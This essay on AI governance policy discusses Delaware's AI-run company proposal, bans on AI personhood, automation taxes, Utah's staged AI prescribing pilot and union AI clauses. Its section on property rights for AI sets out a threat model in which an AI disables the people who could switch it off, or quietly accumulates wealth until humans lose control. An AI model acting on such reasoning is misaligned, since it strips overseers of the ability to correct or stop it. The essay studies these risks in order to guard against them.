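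A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI control money without legally owning it. Anyone with the wallet's key can spend what is in it, and the network doesn't check whether the key holder is human. But if a thief emptied the wallet, the AI would have no claim in court. An AI would also struggle to convert cryptocurrency into dollars, because most large exchanges ask for the identity of a person or company.

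Political spending matters most for human influence. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, American companies have been free to spend unlimited sums on political advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate. That right belongs to the company, so it applies even if an AI system chose the message.

### Companies without people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already allowed a company with nobody in it. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common business form whose owners are called members:

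1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular AI decides.
3. The member transfers money or property to the LLC.
4. The member resigns, leaving a company that owns property and takes instructions only from software.

Under model legislation that many states have copied, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that this rule was only a default, which the operating agreement could override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts were unlikely to accept a result that no legislature had intended. No well-known ruling settles the matter.

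John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, made a related claim in a 2023 essay in *Science*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises his view as being that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from running a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an AI probably could not form an LLC there because the existing rules require human involvement. Both claims can be true, since a human could form the company and leave the AI to run it.

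An owner who is willing to stay on can let an AI run the business without any legal workaround. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, for example, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal would make this arrangement official. In 2025, the legislature passed a resolution assigning the state's AI Commission to draft a law, according to Delaware News. The resulting draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the government relaxes some rules.

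Only an existing Delaware company or other organisation could apply, so an individual would have to form one first. The applicant would describe the business, its risks, the laws it wanted to be exempt from and how it would shut the AI down. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide within 30 days. Nobody could appeal the decision. A successful applicant would form the AIC and become its only member. One AIC could not own another.

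The AI would then run the business. It could sign contracts, buy property and pay profits to the owner. The company could work in any lawful trade except banking, but the AI would have to stay within the purpose stated when the company was formed and keep a signed record of every action. The June draft lets only the owner start a lawsuit in the company's name, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits.

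AICs could test their services only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as organisations. Read literally, this rule would let an AIC sell software to a hospital but not run a shop like Andon Market. It would protect consumers during the trial, but the trial would then produce little evidence about how AI-run companies treat them.

No human would have to approve the AI's decisions. The owner would name a human representative, could replace the AI or close the company at any time, and would owe the company duties of loyalty and care. If the AI stopped working, the owner would have to run the business and appoint another AI within 30 days. These rules would protect the owner's control much better than anyone else's influence, because the company could operate without employees, who can refuse an order or report a crime.

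Court cases often depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is a problem when AI is involved. The draft sensibly presumes that a company knows whatever its AI can work out from training, and that the AI intended the foreseeable results of its actions. A company therefore couldn't win simply because no human knew what its AI was doing.

The liability rules are less clear, but the owner of an AIC would generally not be liable for its debts if the company had assets greater than its debts plus a minimum amount, and at least that minimum in cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum. The exceptions would be fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the owner should have known was outside the company's purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents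 run companies* (2026).

Suppose an AIC with $500,000 causes $5 million of damage to another firm. One clause makes the AIC alone liable for the debt. Another requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC falls below the capital standard, and lets creditors enforce that duty. A court could read the second clause as making the owner pay almost the whole debt, which would leave the owner very little protection from liability, or it could decide that the first clause overrides the second. An ordinary Delaware LLC has no minimum capital requirement, so the AIC may be stricter than Baker suggests. The drafters need to specify which clause prevails before anyone relies on either reading.

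The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24. The committee could suspend state rules for a participant if the responsible agency agreed, but criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Each AIC would have to put "AIC" or the full phrase in its name. Before dealing with another organisation, it would also have to disclose who owned it, when the test would end, what liability protection it had and where to complain. The records that participants give the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders would depend mostly on the committee's final report.

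### The questions from Congress

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and that he warned the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office was reviewing the letter in late October. On 19 November, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill, which would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass. Legislators will probably take it up in 2027.

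Comer's question about industry is a good one. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan together, and Norm Ai describes its role as a partnership with the state. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it. As secretary of state, she would chair the committee, set the minimum capital, and administer the sandbox unless she delegated that job. Delaware also has a financial interest, since corporate taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

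### What the personhood bans forbid

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah banned legal personhood for AI between 2022 and 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and parts of nature. Bills in Kentucky and Ohio deal specifically with AI.

| Law or bill | What it forbids | Does it stop an AI from running a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | No |
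| North Dakota, 2023 | The legal term "person" "does not include" artificial intelligence | Probably not |
| Utah, 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Probably not |
| Kentucky proposal, 2026 | Treating AI as a person, or using it as "a shield from criminal liability" | No, but people behind the company could still face prosecution |
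| Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 | AI personhood, AI ownership of property, and AI serving as a director, officer or manager | Yes, if the AI holds the post formally |

The bans in force do not cover AI-run companies, because the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. Utah also has a separate law, in force since 2024, that gives legal status to organisations governed through blockchain software. North Dakota's definition of "person" could matter if another statute required a manager to be a "person". Delaware's drafters evidently saw that problem, since their bill expands "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager.

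Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, proposed the Kentucky law, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Its second part may do more good than its first, because a defendant might well blame a chatbot, while no court is close to declaring one a person.

Companies have already used a similar defence in civil cases. A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not cover its service. A federal judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) see a pattern of AI companies claiming free speech protection for their systems' output while avoiding responsibility for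 the results. They want the people who build machines to be held responsible for them. However, a ban on AI personhood wouldn't have affected the case, because Character.AI relied on its users' rights and claimed none for the chatbot.

Ohio's bill goes furthest because it bans specific powers. But an owner could comply by naming a human manager who does whatever the AI recommends.

### The argument for giving AI property and contracts

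In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying AI these powers could be dangerous. They consider future systems with their own long-term goals, some of which people don't share. People could switch such a system off, so it would have a reason to disable them first. Knowing that, people would have a reason to attack before it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

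Salib and Goldstein propose changing AI systems' incentives by giving them the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. An AI with those rights could earn things it wanted through many small trades with people, and would lose that future income if it attacked them. They compare this to countries that avoid war because they profit from trading with each other. They expect a right to humane treatment to do much less to prevent conflict, because it creates no trade.

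Suppose, for example, that seizing control is worth 100 to an AI, that trade with people is worth 8 a year, and that the AI values each year's income at 95 percent of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 8 ÷ 0.05, or 160, so the AI gains more by keeping the peace. If people have less to offer and trade brings only 4 a year, trade is worth 80, and the AI gains more by attacking. The rights work best while AI still needs something from people, and gradual disempowerment would reduce that need.

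Peace also wouldn't guarantee human influence. An AI that could own property might save nearly all its income, buy shares and land, and become far richer than any human without breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein's proposal addresses violent conflict, so a society could adopt it successfully and still lose control peacefully.

### The argument against company-like rights

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both routes to personhood. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They argue that natural personhood rests on consciousness, which current AI systems are unlikely to have. They add that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because frontier AI increasingly works in swarms. Property law has a similar difficulty, since a court would need to know which of a thousand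 copies of a system owned a house.

They object to company-like rights for AI systems, conscious or not, because "machine corporations" would lead to a loss of human control. Such a company could copy its best manager overnight, work without pause and reinvest the money that rivals spend on wages. Human-run firms would have to imitate it or close. People might still own the shares, but they would have lost their influence as workers and managers. An owner who interfered with the AI would probably earn less than one who left it alone.

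A narrower fear is that rights would make dangerous AI impossible to switch off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), the legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon reply that American law balances even fundamental rights against public safety. A court might object to permanent deletion, but the law would almost always permit a reversible pause that saved the system's state. Alexander and Simon don't advocate building such systems. Their reply is persuasive about emergencies, but gradual disempowerment may never produce one. Pausing a rich AI also does nothing about its property, and a government that relied on its taxes might hesitate to pause it.

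Delaware's plan satisfies neither side. It would let an AI manage and sign contracts, which worries Hoel and Aguirre. But all the profit would belong to the owner, so the AI would have nothing of its own to lose and would lack the incentive to cooperate that Salib and Goldstein want to create.

The case for withholding property from AI systems is stronger while people can still control them. People don't yet need to offer these systems property to get them to cooperate, and ownership would be hard to take back. If AI systems are becoming able to resist control, Salib and Goldstein's argument would be worth reconsidering, preferably before the systems gain bargaining power.

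### Rules for AI-run companies and ways around them

Delaware's supporters have a fair point that hidden AI is worse than registered AI. They argue in a Fortune op-ed that a legal form gives courts "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, similarly argues that the law can't function without a way to identify who is responsible for an AI agent and ensure there is money to pay for harm. A legislature could meet both needs while keeping a human in charge.

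Hoel and Aguirre recommend control by a natural person, registration and "readable decisions". Delaware's draft provides for registration and a written record of actions. It doesn't ensure control by a natural person, because the owner can be another corporation and the human representative needn't control anything.

Five rules cover most of what a legislature might want. An owner could try to avoid each one by using a nominee (a person who lends their name to someone else's business) or a company in another country.

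| Rule | Evasion with a nominee | Evasion offshore |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible human owner | A paid stand-in signs the filings and follows the AI | A foreign parent company keeps its owners secret |
| A cap on what the AI may spend | Ten stand-ins each own a company just under the cap | A foreign affiliate makes the purchase |
| Compulsory insurance | The stand-in understates what the AI does, and the insurer later refuses to pay | The owner's own offshore insurer issues a policy it can't honour |
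| Registration of AI-run companies | The stand-in registers as the manager of an ordinary company | The company registers abroad and sells online |
| A duty to dissolve if no human is in control | The stand-in closes the company and opens another with the same AI | The assets leave before a court acts |

Nominees are hard to catch if the law requires only a name. The law could instead define the controller as whoever can change the AI, stop it and take the money, and require that person to be a living human. Spending caps would then apply to everything one controller runs. Such a rule needs reliable records of who owns companies, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a recent requirement to report their real owners.

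Offshore companies may become a bigger problem if other governments welcome them. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes Argentine President Javier Milei's proposal for a company with no human shareholder, owner or director, whereas even Delaware's draft would dissolve an AIC that had no owner.

A country can set conditions for using its own institutions, even though it can't control what Argentina registers. Its land registry could refuse buyers with no identifiable human controller, and its banks could refuse them accounts. Its courts could decline to enforce contracts for an unregistered AI-run company but still let customers sue it. This would give the company a reason to register without punishing the people it dealt with. These measures work best for land, local shares and bank accounts, and worst for software sold online for cryptocurrency.

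Political spending needs a separate rule, because a company can affect an election with a sum too small to trigger most caps. A legislature could require that a named human approve every political payment and that the approvals be public. American courts might cite *Citizens United* to strike down a ban on political spending by AI-run companies. A disclosure rule is more likely to survive, because the same ruling upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one.

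## Slowing delegation with taxes and staged approval

A government can slow the replacement of staff with AI by making it more expensive, usually through an automation levy, or by requiring employers to do it in stages. Restrictions on what AI systems may own or sign do little to slow an employer that wants to replace its staff.

Legislators could tax AI in many ways. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things ranging from data centres' water to robotaxis. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other American progressives have suggested taxing either the energy data centres use or tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan to spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care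 if AI causes mass unemployment.

### Three aims that need different taxes

A levy can correct a tax bias against labour, give workers time to adjust, or raise revenue. Each aim calls for a different design:

- Correcting a bias means taxing software and machines about as heavily as the workers they compete with. The right rate depends on the size of the gap, and cutting taxes on wages would also narrow it.
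- Giving workers time means taxing new automation for a limited period, at a rate that falls as people retrain or retire.
- Raising revenue means a permanent tax on something large and hard to hide, such as consumer spending.

Using a tax to slow automation conflicts with using it to raise revenue, because a company that keeps its staff to avoid the tax pays nothing. A government that came to rely on the revenue would also have a reason to want more automation.

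### How taxes can favour software

Suppose an employer can get a task done for 100 in wages plus 25 percent tax, or for 110 in software plus 5 percent tax. The worker is cheaper before tax, but after tax the worker costs 125 and the software 115.5, so the employer buys the software. The task now uses more resources, and someone has lost a job. A software tax of about 13.6 percent would raise the software's cost to 125, the same as the worker's.

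The tax rates in this example are close to real ones. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American labour bears an effective tax of 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits people lose when they find work. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and then to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Much of the fall came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of an investment sooner. In 2025, Congress made the most generous of these rules permanent, which lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year.

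The example simplifies how these taxes work. The 5 percent applies to the return on an investment after depreciation, not to the full price of the software, so the real gap may be wider. A company that rents AI by the token can deduct the bill immediately, as it does wages. In that case, the bias comes mainly from taxes on employees' pay and tax breaks for the data centre's owner.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best policy would tax labour at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent, with no separate automation tax, and would raise employment by 4 percent. If Congress left the existing taxes alone, the best automation tax would be 10.15 percent. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut their costs by more than that. The software in the example saves 7.6 percent, so the employer would keep the worker.

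That tax would raise employment by 1.1 percent, but the overall welfare gain would be worth only 0.09 percent of people's consumption, because the tax would prevent only the automation that barely saves money.

The American technology think tank ITIF (2020) replied that taxing machinery more heavily would significantly reduce wage growth. The Tax Foundation pointed out that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do other productive work. How much this point matters depends on how easily they find that work. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that losing a job permanently lowers workers' earnings by about 15 percent, the midpoint of most published estimates.

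### The case against taxing machines and its exceptions

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, governments should tax what people consume rather than companies' inputs. Taxing inputs makes production wasteful, which leaves less to redistribute. Inputs include factory robots and AI models that handle insurers' claims.

The proof assumes that a government can tax every good and every kind of labour at a separate rate. A real income tax depends on how much people earn, not what work they do. A government therefore can't cut taxes for warehouse packers without also cutting them for lawyers who earn the same by working a few hours a week. A robot tax could help the packers by raising their pre-tax wages.

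*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) calculates how large a robot tax should be. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. People choose their occupation before they start work and can't change it later, while robots become steadily cheaper. The best robot tax in the model is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers who chose their jobs before robots became cheap, but a permanent tax would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots will soon do. However, every later government would be tempted to bring the tax back to help its own routine workers.

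Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, made fewer assumptions about how robots and workers combine. They assumed that all workers face the same income tax schedule and used evidence on how industrial robots had changed American wages at different income levels. Their published estimate of the best tax is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). An earlier draft put it at 3.78 to 6.42 percent, so the exact figure is less reliable than the conclusion that the tax should be small. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax might even fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would affect wages less.

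Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on wanting to redistribute income. They assume that displaced workers need time to change occupation and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Companies ignore that hardship when they decide how fast to automate. The best policy is therefore a tax that slows automation considerably, which raises welfare by 4 percent. The tax would end once the affected generations had found new work or retired. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour temporary taxes. They cite evidence that by 2007, the wages of Americans who had held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16 percent relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

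But *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero, because the lost investment outweighs the benefits of redistribution. The paper compares long-run outcomes, so its result is a stronger argument against a permanent tax than against a twenty-year one.

Most of this evidence concerns industrial robots. AI also threatens office jobs, and *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs.

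None of these models includes a value for human influence. Someone who cares about it could reasonably want a higher or longer-lasting tax, but nobody has calculated how much higher. Even a higher rate may not achieve much. If a task costs 125 with a human and 2 with AI, a 10 percent tax raises the AI price to 2.2, and it would take a 6,150 percent tax to make the two equal. Taxes of the size economists recommend would protect jobs in which AI is slightly cheaper, and companies would go on automating the rest.

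### Paying for government when wages fall

Ramzanali reports that about three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If wages make up half of a country's output and the government taxes them at 25 percent, it collects 12.5 percent of output. If wages fall to a tenth of output, the same tax collects 2.5 percent, while more people need help.

Bill Gates made a similar argument for a robot tax in 2017. Guerreiro and colleagues disagree, because automation in their model increases output and total tax revenue. In that model, though, many workers become more valuable as robots spread. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers an economy in which AI can do nearly all paid work.

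While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on consumption taxes, which could cover the AI services that households buy. Businesses would generally be exempt, in line with Diamond and Mirrlees. Taxes on chips and robots would become important only later, if AI systems used a growing share of resources for purposes that didn't benefit people. The government would then have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year, since taking too much would slow its growth and taking too little would leave people with hardly any benefit. In a simple version of the model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent.

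Timing also matters for taxes meant to influence what engineers invent. Korinek and Lockwood discuss research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on robots can encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. The tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

Revenue from AI taxes would keep schools and hospitals open, but a government funded by it would depend less on its citizens, as oil-funded governments do. A one-time tax paid in company shares could at least give the public a stake in the companies.

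### Choosing what to tax

A tax can slow the replacement of workers only if it changes employers' decisions. The main tax options differ in how well they do this and how easily companies can avoid them.

| What the government taxes | Effect on the decision to replace a worker | Evidence a tax office could use | Easiest way to avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Makes each machine more expensive | Purchase records, given a workable definition of a robot | Calling the machine something else, or using software |
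| Computing power | Makes all AI more expensive, including AI that helps workers | Chip sales and data centre records | Using more efficient models, or running them abroad |
| Tokens | Makes AI use more expensive, unless businesses are exempt | AI companies' bills and cloud providers' logs | Running an open model on the company's own computers |
| Profits | Almost none | Company accounts | Recording profits in a low-tax country |
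| Layoffs | Makes dismissing staff more expensive | Payroll records and layoff notices | Leaving vacancies unfilled |

A profits tax is the easiest to collect but does the least to slow automation. Suppose a company would make a profit of 10 with human staff and 12 with AI. A 50% tax would leave it with 5 or 6, so AI would still be the better choice. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this for a tax that takes the same share of all profits, and shows that a charge on each automated task changes the decision. A profits tax also collects nothing from unprofitable companies, which Ramzanali says still include OpenAI and Anthropic.

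Taxing layoffs affects the decision more directly, but it would favour new companies that had never had employees over older ones replacing their staff. It could also discourage employers from hiring people they might later have to dismiss.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the most detailed case for taxing tokens. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill, so at 10 percent an AI company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged for tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax, even if the data centre was abroad. This would help countries that use AI but have no large AI companies.

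The number of tokens is hard to check. It depends on the language and on how the model divides up text, so the same sentence can produce different counts. AI companies could also under-report their tokens, secretly switch to a cheaper model or run up hidden "reasoning" tokens that an auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks:

1. The cloud provider compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own records.
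2. If it can't verify the count, the government charges for the average use of that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil.
3. If that also fails, the AI company has to let auditors examine how the model produced its answers.

They acknowledge that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now auditors would need access to the models themselves. A company that runs an open model on its own machines would escape all three stages. Detecting such a company might require a register of advanced chips or monitoring built into the hardware.

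The main alternative is to tax computing power by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Operations may be easier to audit than tokens. But if engineers halve the number of operations a model needs to build a website, the tax halves too, although the model replaces just as much human work. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens track the value of the work better. They do in this example, but not always, since a model may need only a few tokens to refuse a loan and thousands to write a bedtime story.

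A more serious problem is that their proposal would tax only final consumers. A family would pay tax on its chatbot, but an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay nothing. Exempting businesses follows Korinek and Lockwood's advice on raising revenue, but it does almost nothing to stop employers from replacing people. A token tax meant to slow delegation would have to cover businesses, which would also raise the cost of useful AI.

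### South Korea's "robot tax"

In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation, as Beraja and Zorzi note. According to press reports at the time, the cut was up to two percentage points. Articles about automation levies often call this the world's first robot tax, although it didn't tax robots.

South Korea's subsidy cut made robots more expensive, so the nickname "robot tax" has some basis. But no company had to count its robots or pay a charge on them, so the cut doesn't show whether a tax office could define a robot or catch companies that hid theirs. It does suggest an easier first step for other countries, which could look for subsidies to cut before designing a new tax. The European Parliament considered a robot tax the same year and rejected it.

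### Utah's staged approval

A tax raises the price of automation but lets companies decide how much to buy. Staged approval limits the amount directly, so it can slow delegation even when AI costs almost nothing.

Utah's prescribing pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

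Acne is a sensible place to start because the treatments on the list are unlikely to cause serious harm. The stages are also easy to verify, since a regulator only has to count patients. But they are much better at revealing common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing one would be only about 10 percent among the first 100 patients and 39 percent among the first 500. Finding rare mistakes would then depend on the size of the weekly sample and on how carefully physicians read it.

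For riskier medicines, a regulator could require a low enough error rate at each stage as well as a minimum number of patients. It could also send the system back a stage if errors rose, or return it to the first stage when the company replaced the underlying model.

Staged approval like Utah's slows delegation only briefly. A popular app could reach 500 patients within weeks, and physicians would then have a much smaller role permanently. Staged approval tests whether AI is ready to take over a task, not whether people should keep doing it. To preserve human influence, a state could cap the share of prescriptions that AI may issue and raise the cap a little each year. It could also permanently reserve some cases for physicians so that they keep their skills. Patients would wait longer as a result, which may be hard to justify for minor prescriptions such as acne cream.

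### Moratoriums on data centres

Banning new data centres is a much blunter way to slow AI. In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. Many local campaigns have more immediate concerns, such as electricity bills, water and noise, which a local ban can address.

A ban on new data centres is less suited to slowing delegation. Existing data centres would keep running, and more efficient models could do more work on the same chips. If computing power did become scarce, its price would rise for a hospital using AI to detect tumours as well as for a company using it to replace its call centre. Companies that already owned data centres would benefit, because new competitors couldn't build any.

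Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their energy use, and resumed accepting a limited number of applications in 2022. Developers built many data centres across the border in Johor, Malaysia, close enough to serve customers in Singapore. A town or state that bans data centres has even less control over delegation, because its employers can still replace staff with AI that runs elsewhere.

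## Bargaining over AI at work

Workers can slow delegation to AI without new laws if they have a union and their employer still needs them. Since 2023, American writers, actors, dockworkers and hotel staff have negotiated limits on AI or automation. In Germany and China, the law gives some employees comparable protection without a union contract.

### Five kinds of clause

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors. Both bargain with an alliance of the major studios. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers and bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The examples below come from the *Master Contract* that USMX and the ILA signed in March 2025, and from the WGA's 2023 and 2026 summaries of its own deals.

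| What the clause does | Contract | Example | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans a use | Ports | "No remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes shall be used at any port" | Automate other equipment |
| Requires consent | Writers, 2023 | "Company cannot require writer to use AI software" | Look for a writer who wants to use it |
| Guarantees staffing | Ports | "one operator per machine" | Buy fewer, faster machines |
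| Pays for displacement | Ports | "$1.00 per weight ton of containerized cargo" | Replace the workers and pay |
| Gives notice and a say | Writers, 2026 | "Companies must give the Guild written notice" | Go ahead after the discussion |

Bans and staffing rules preserve a job even after the person doing it retires. Payments compensate the worker but let the job disappear, so they protect incomes better than they protect human influence. Consent clauses are weak when the employer can easily hire someone else. SAG-AFTRA replied "The short answer is yes" when actors asked whether a producer could refuse to hire them for declining a digital replica.

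### Writers and actors

In 2023, the writers demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that it not supply source material, and that studios not train AI on writers' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology. After a 148-day strike, the writers' guild won rules close to its first two demands. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids training AI on writers' work.

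Under the main rule, AI text doesn't count as "literary material", so a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay the lower fee for a rewrite. According to the guild's *Artificial intelligence* page, the writer would count as the script's first writer. This removes much of the saving from starting with an AI draft, if the studio hires a writer at all.

The guild also wanted a minimum of six writers on a series before a studio approved it, and up to twelve afterwards. It won a minimum of three before approval, but only in development rooms that already had three or more writers. After approval, the minimum is between three and six, depending on the number of episodes, and it doesn't apply if a single writer writes the whole season. That exception suits creators who like to work alone, but it would also cover one writer using AI with the studio's permission.

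The 2026 round of talks between Hollywood studios and the writers' guild took less than a month, as KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reports. The guild kept its 2023 protections and added one on AI training. A studio that licenses scripts to an AI developer must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, though the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

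In 2023, according to the Authors Guild, studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose. The actors' union won rules requiring consent for these replicas. It won less on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that resemble no identifiable person. A studio had to notify the union and offer to bargain, and Loeb & Loeb (2023), a law firm, noted that any claim was limited to money.

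Before the 2026 talks, observers expected the union to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay a human's wage into a union fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* quotes studio sources who called this a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios agreed instead that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages larger than the wage a human would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

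The deal does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and he expects each dispute to take about a month. This is plausible because a studio can budget for a fixed tax but not for an unknown award. The risk for actors is that an arbitrator counts a lower cost as value. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91 percent of voting members approved the deal, though only 19 percent of members voted.

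There is little evidence yet of what these clauses have changed. If studios still called synthetic actors hypothetical in 2026, the 2023 rule may have deterred studios from using them, or the technology may not have been good enough. For writers, the bigger change since 2023 has been a shortage of work. The guild's western branch counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. The strike caused some of that drop, but studios were also ordering fewer series, which AI clauses could not prevent.

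### Ports and hotels

The ILA had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive, but it won a narrower ban. The contract prohibits "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a handful of staff could still be allowed. The detailed rules matter more than the ban. They let operators run new yard cranes remotely, but a union member must control the movement of cargo, and each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

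A terminal that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing. The union can delay a machine for seven months or more this way, but it can't veto it.

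An operator caught breaking these rules pays $10,000 a day. An experienced dockworker has earned basic pay of $54 an hour since October 2026, or $432 for an eight-hour day, so the penalty equals the daily basic pay of about 23 dockworkers. A terminal that replaced 50 dockworkers could pay the penalty and still save money. The union has a stronger sanction, because it may withhold labour from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation.

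Las Vegas hotel workers concentrated on compensation. In November 2023, the Culinary Workers Union, which had asked for stronger protection against technology, reached five-year deals with the three largest employers on the Strip, covering roughly 40,000 people. NPR reported that under the deals, workers who lose their jobs to technology or AI will get $2,000 for each year of service and can try for a job in another department. A housekeeper with ten years' service would receive $20,000, well under a year's pay. The hotel can still automate the job, and would recover the payment from less than a year of saved wages.

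### Works councils and Chinese courts

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, employers have also had to consult the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

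This power is strongest against surveillance. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court declined to make an employer block ChatGPT, because staff used it through their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there. The council has less power when AI replaces workers. In companies with more than 20 employees, it can demand a "social plan", usually severance pay, when a major reorganisation harms staff. The conciliation board can impose the plan but can't stop the reorganisation.

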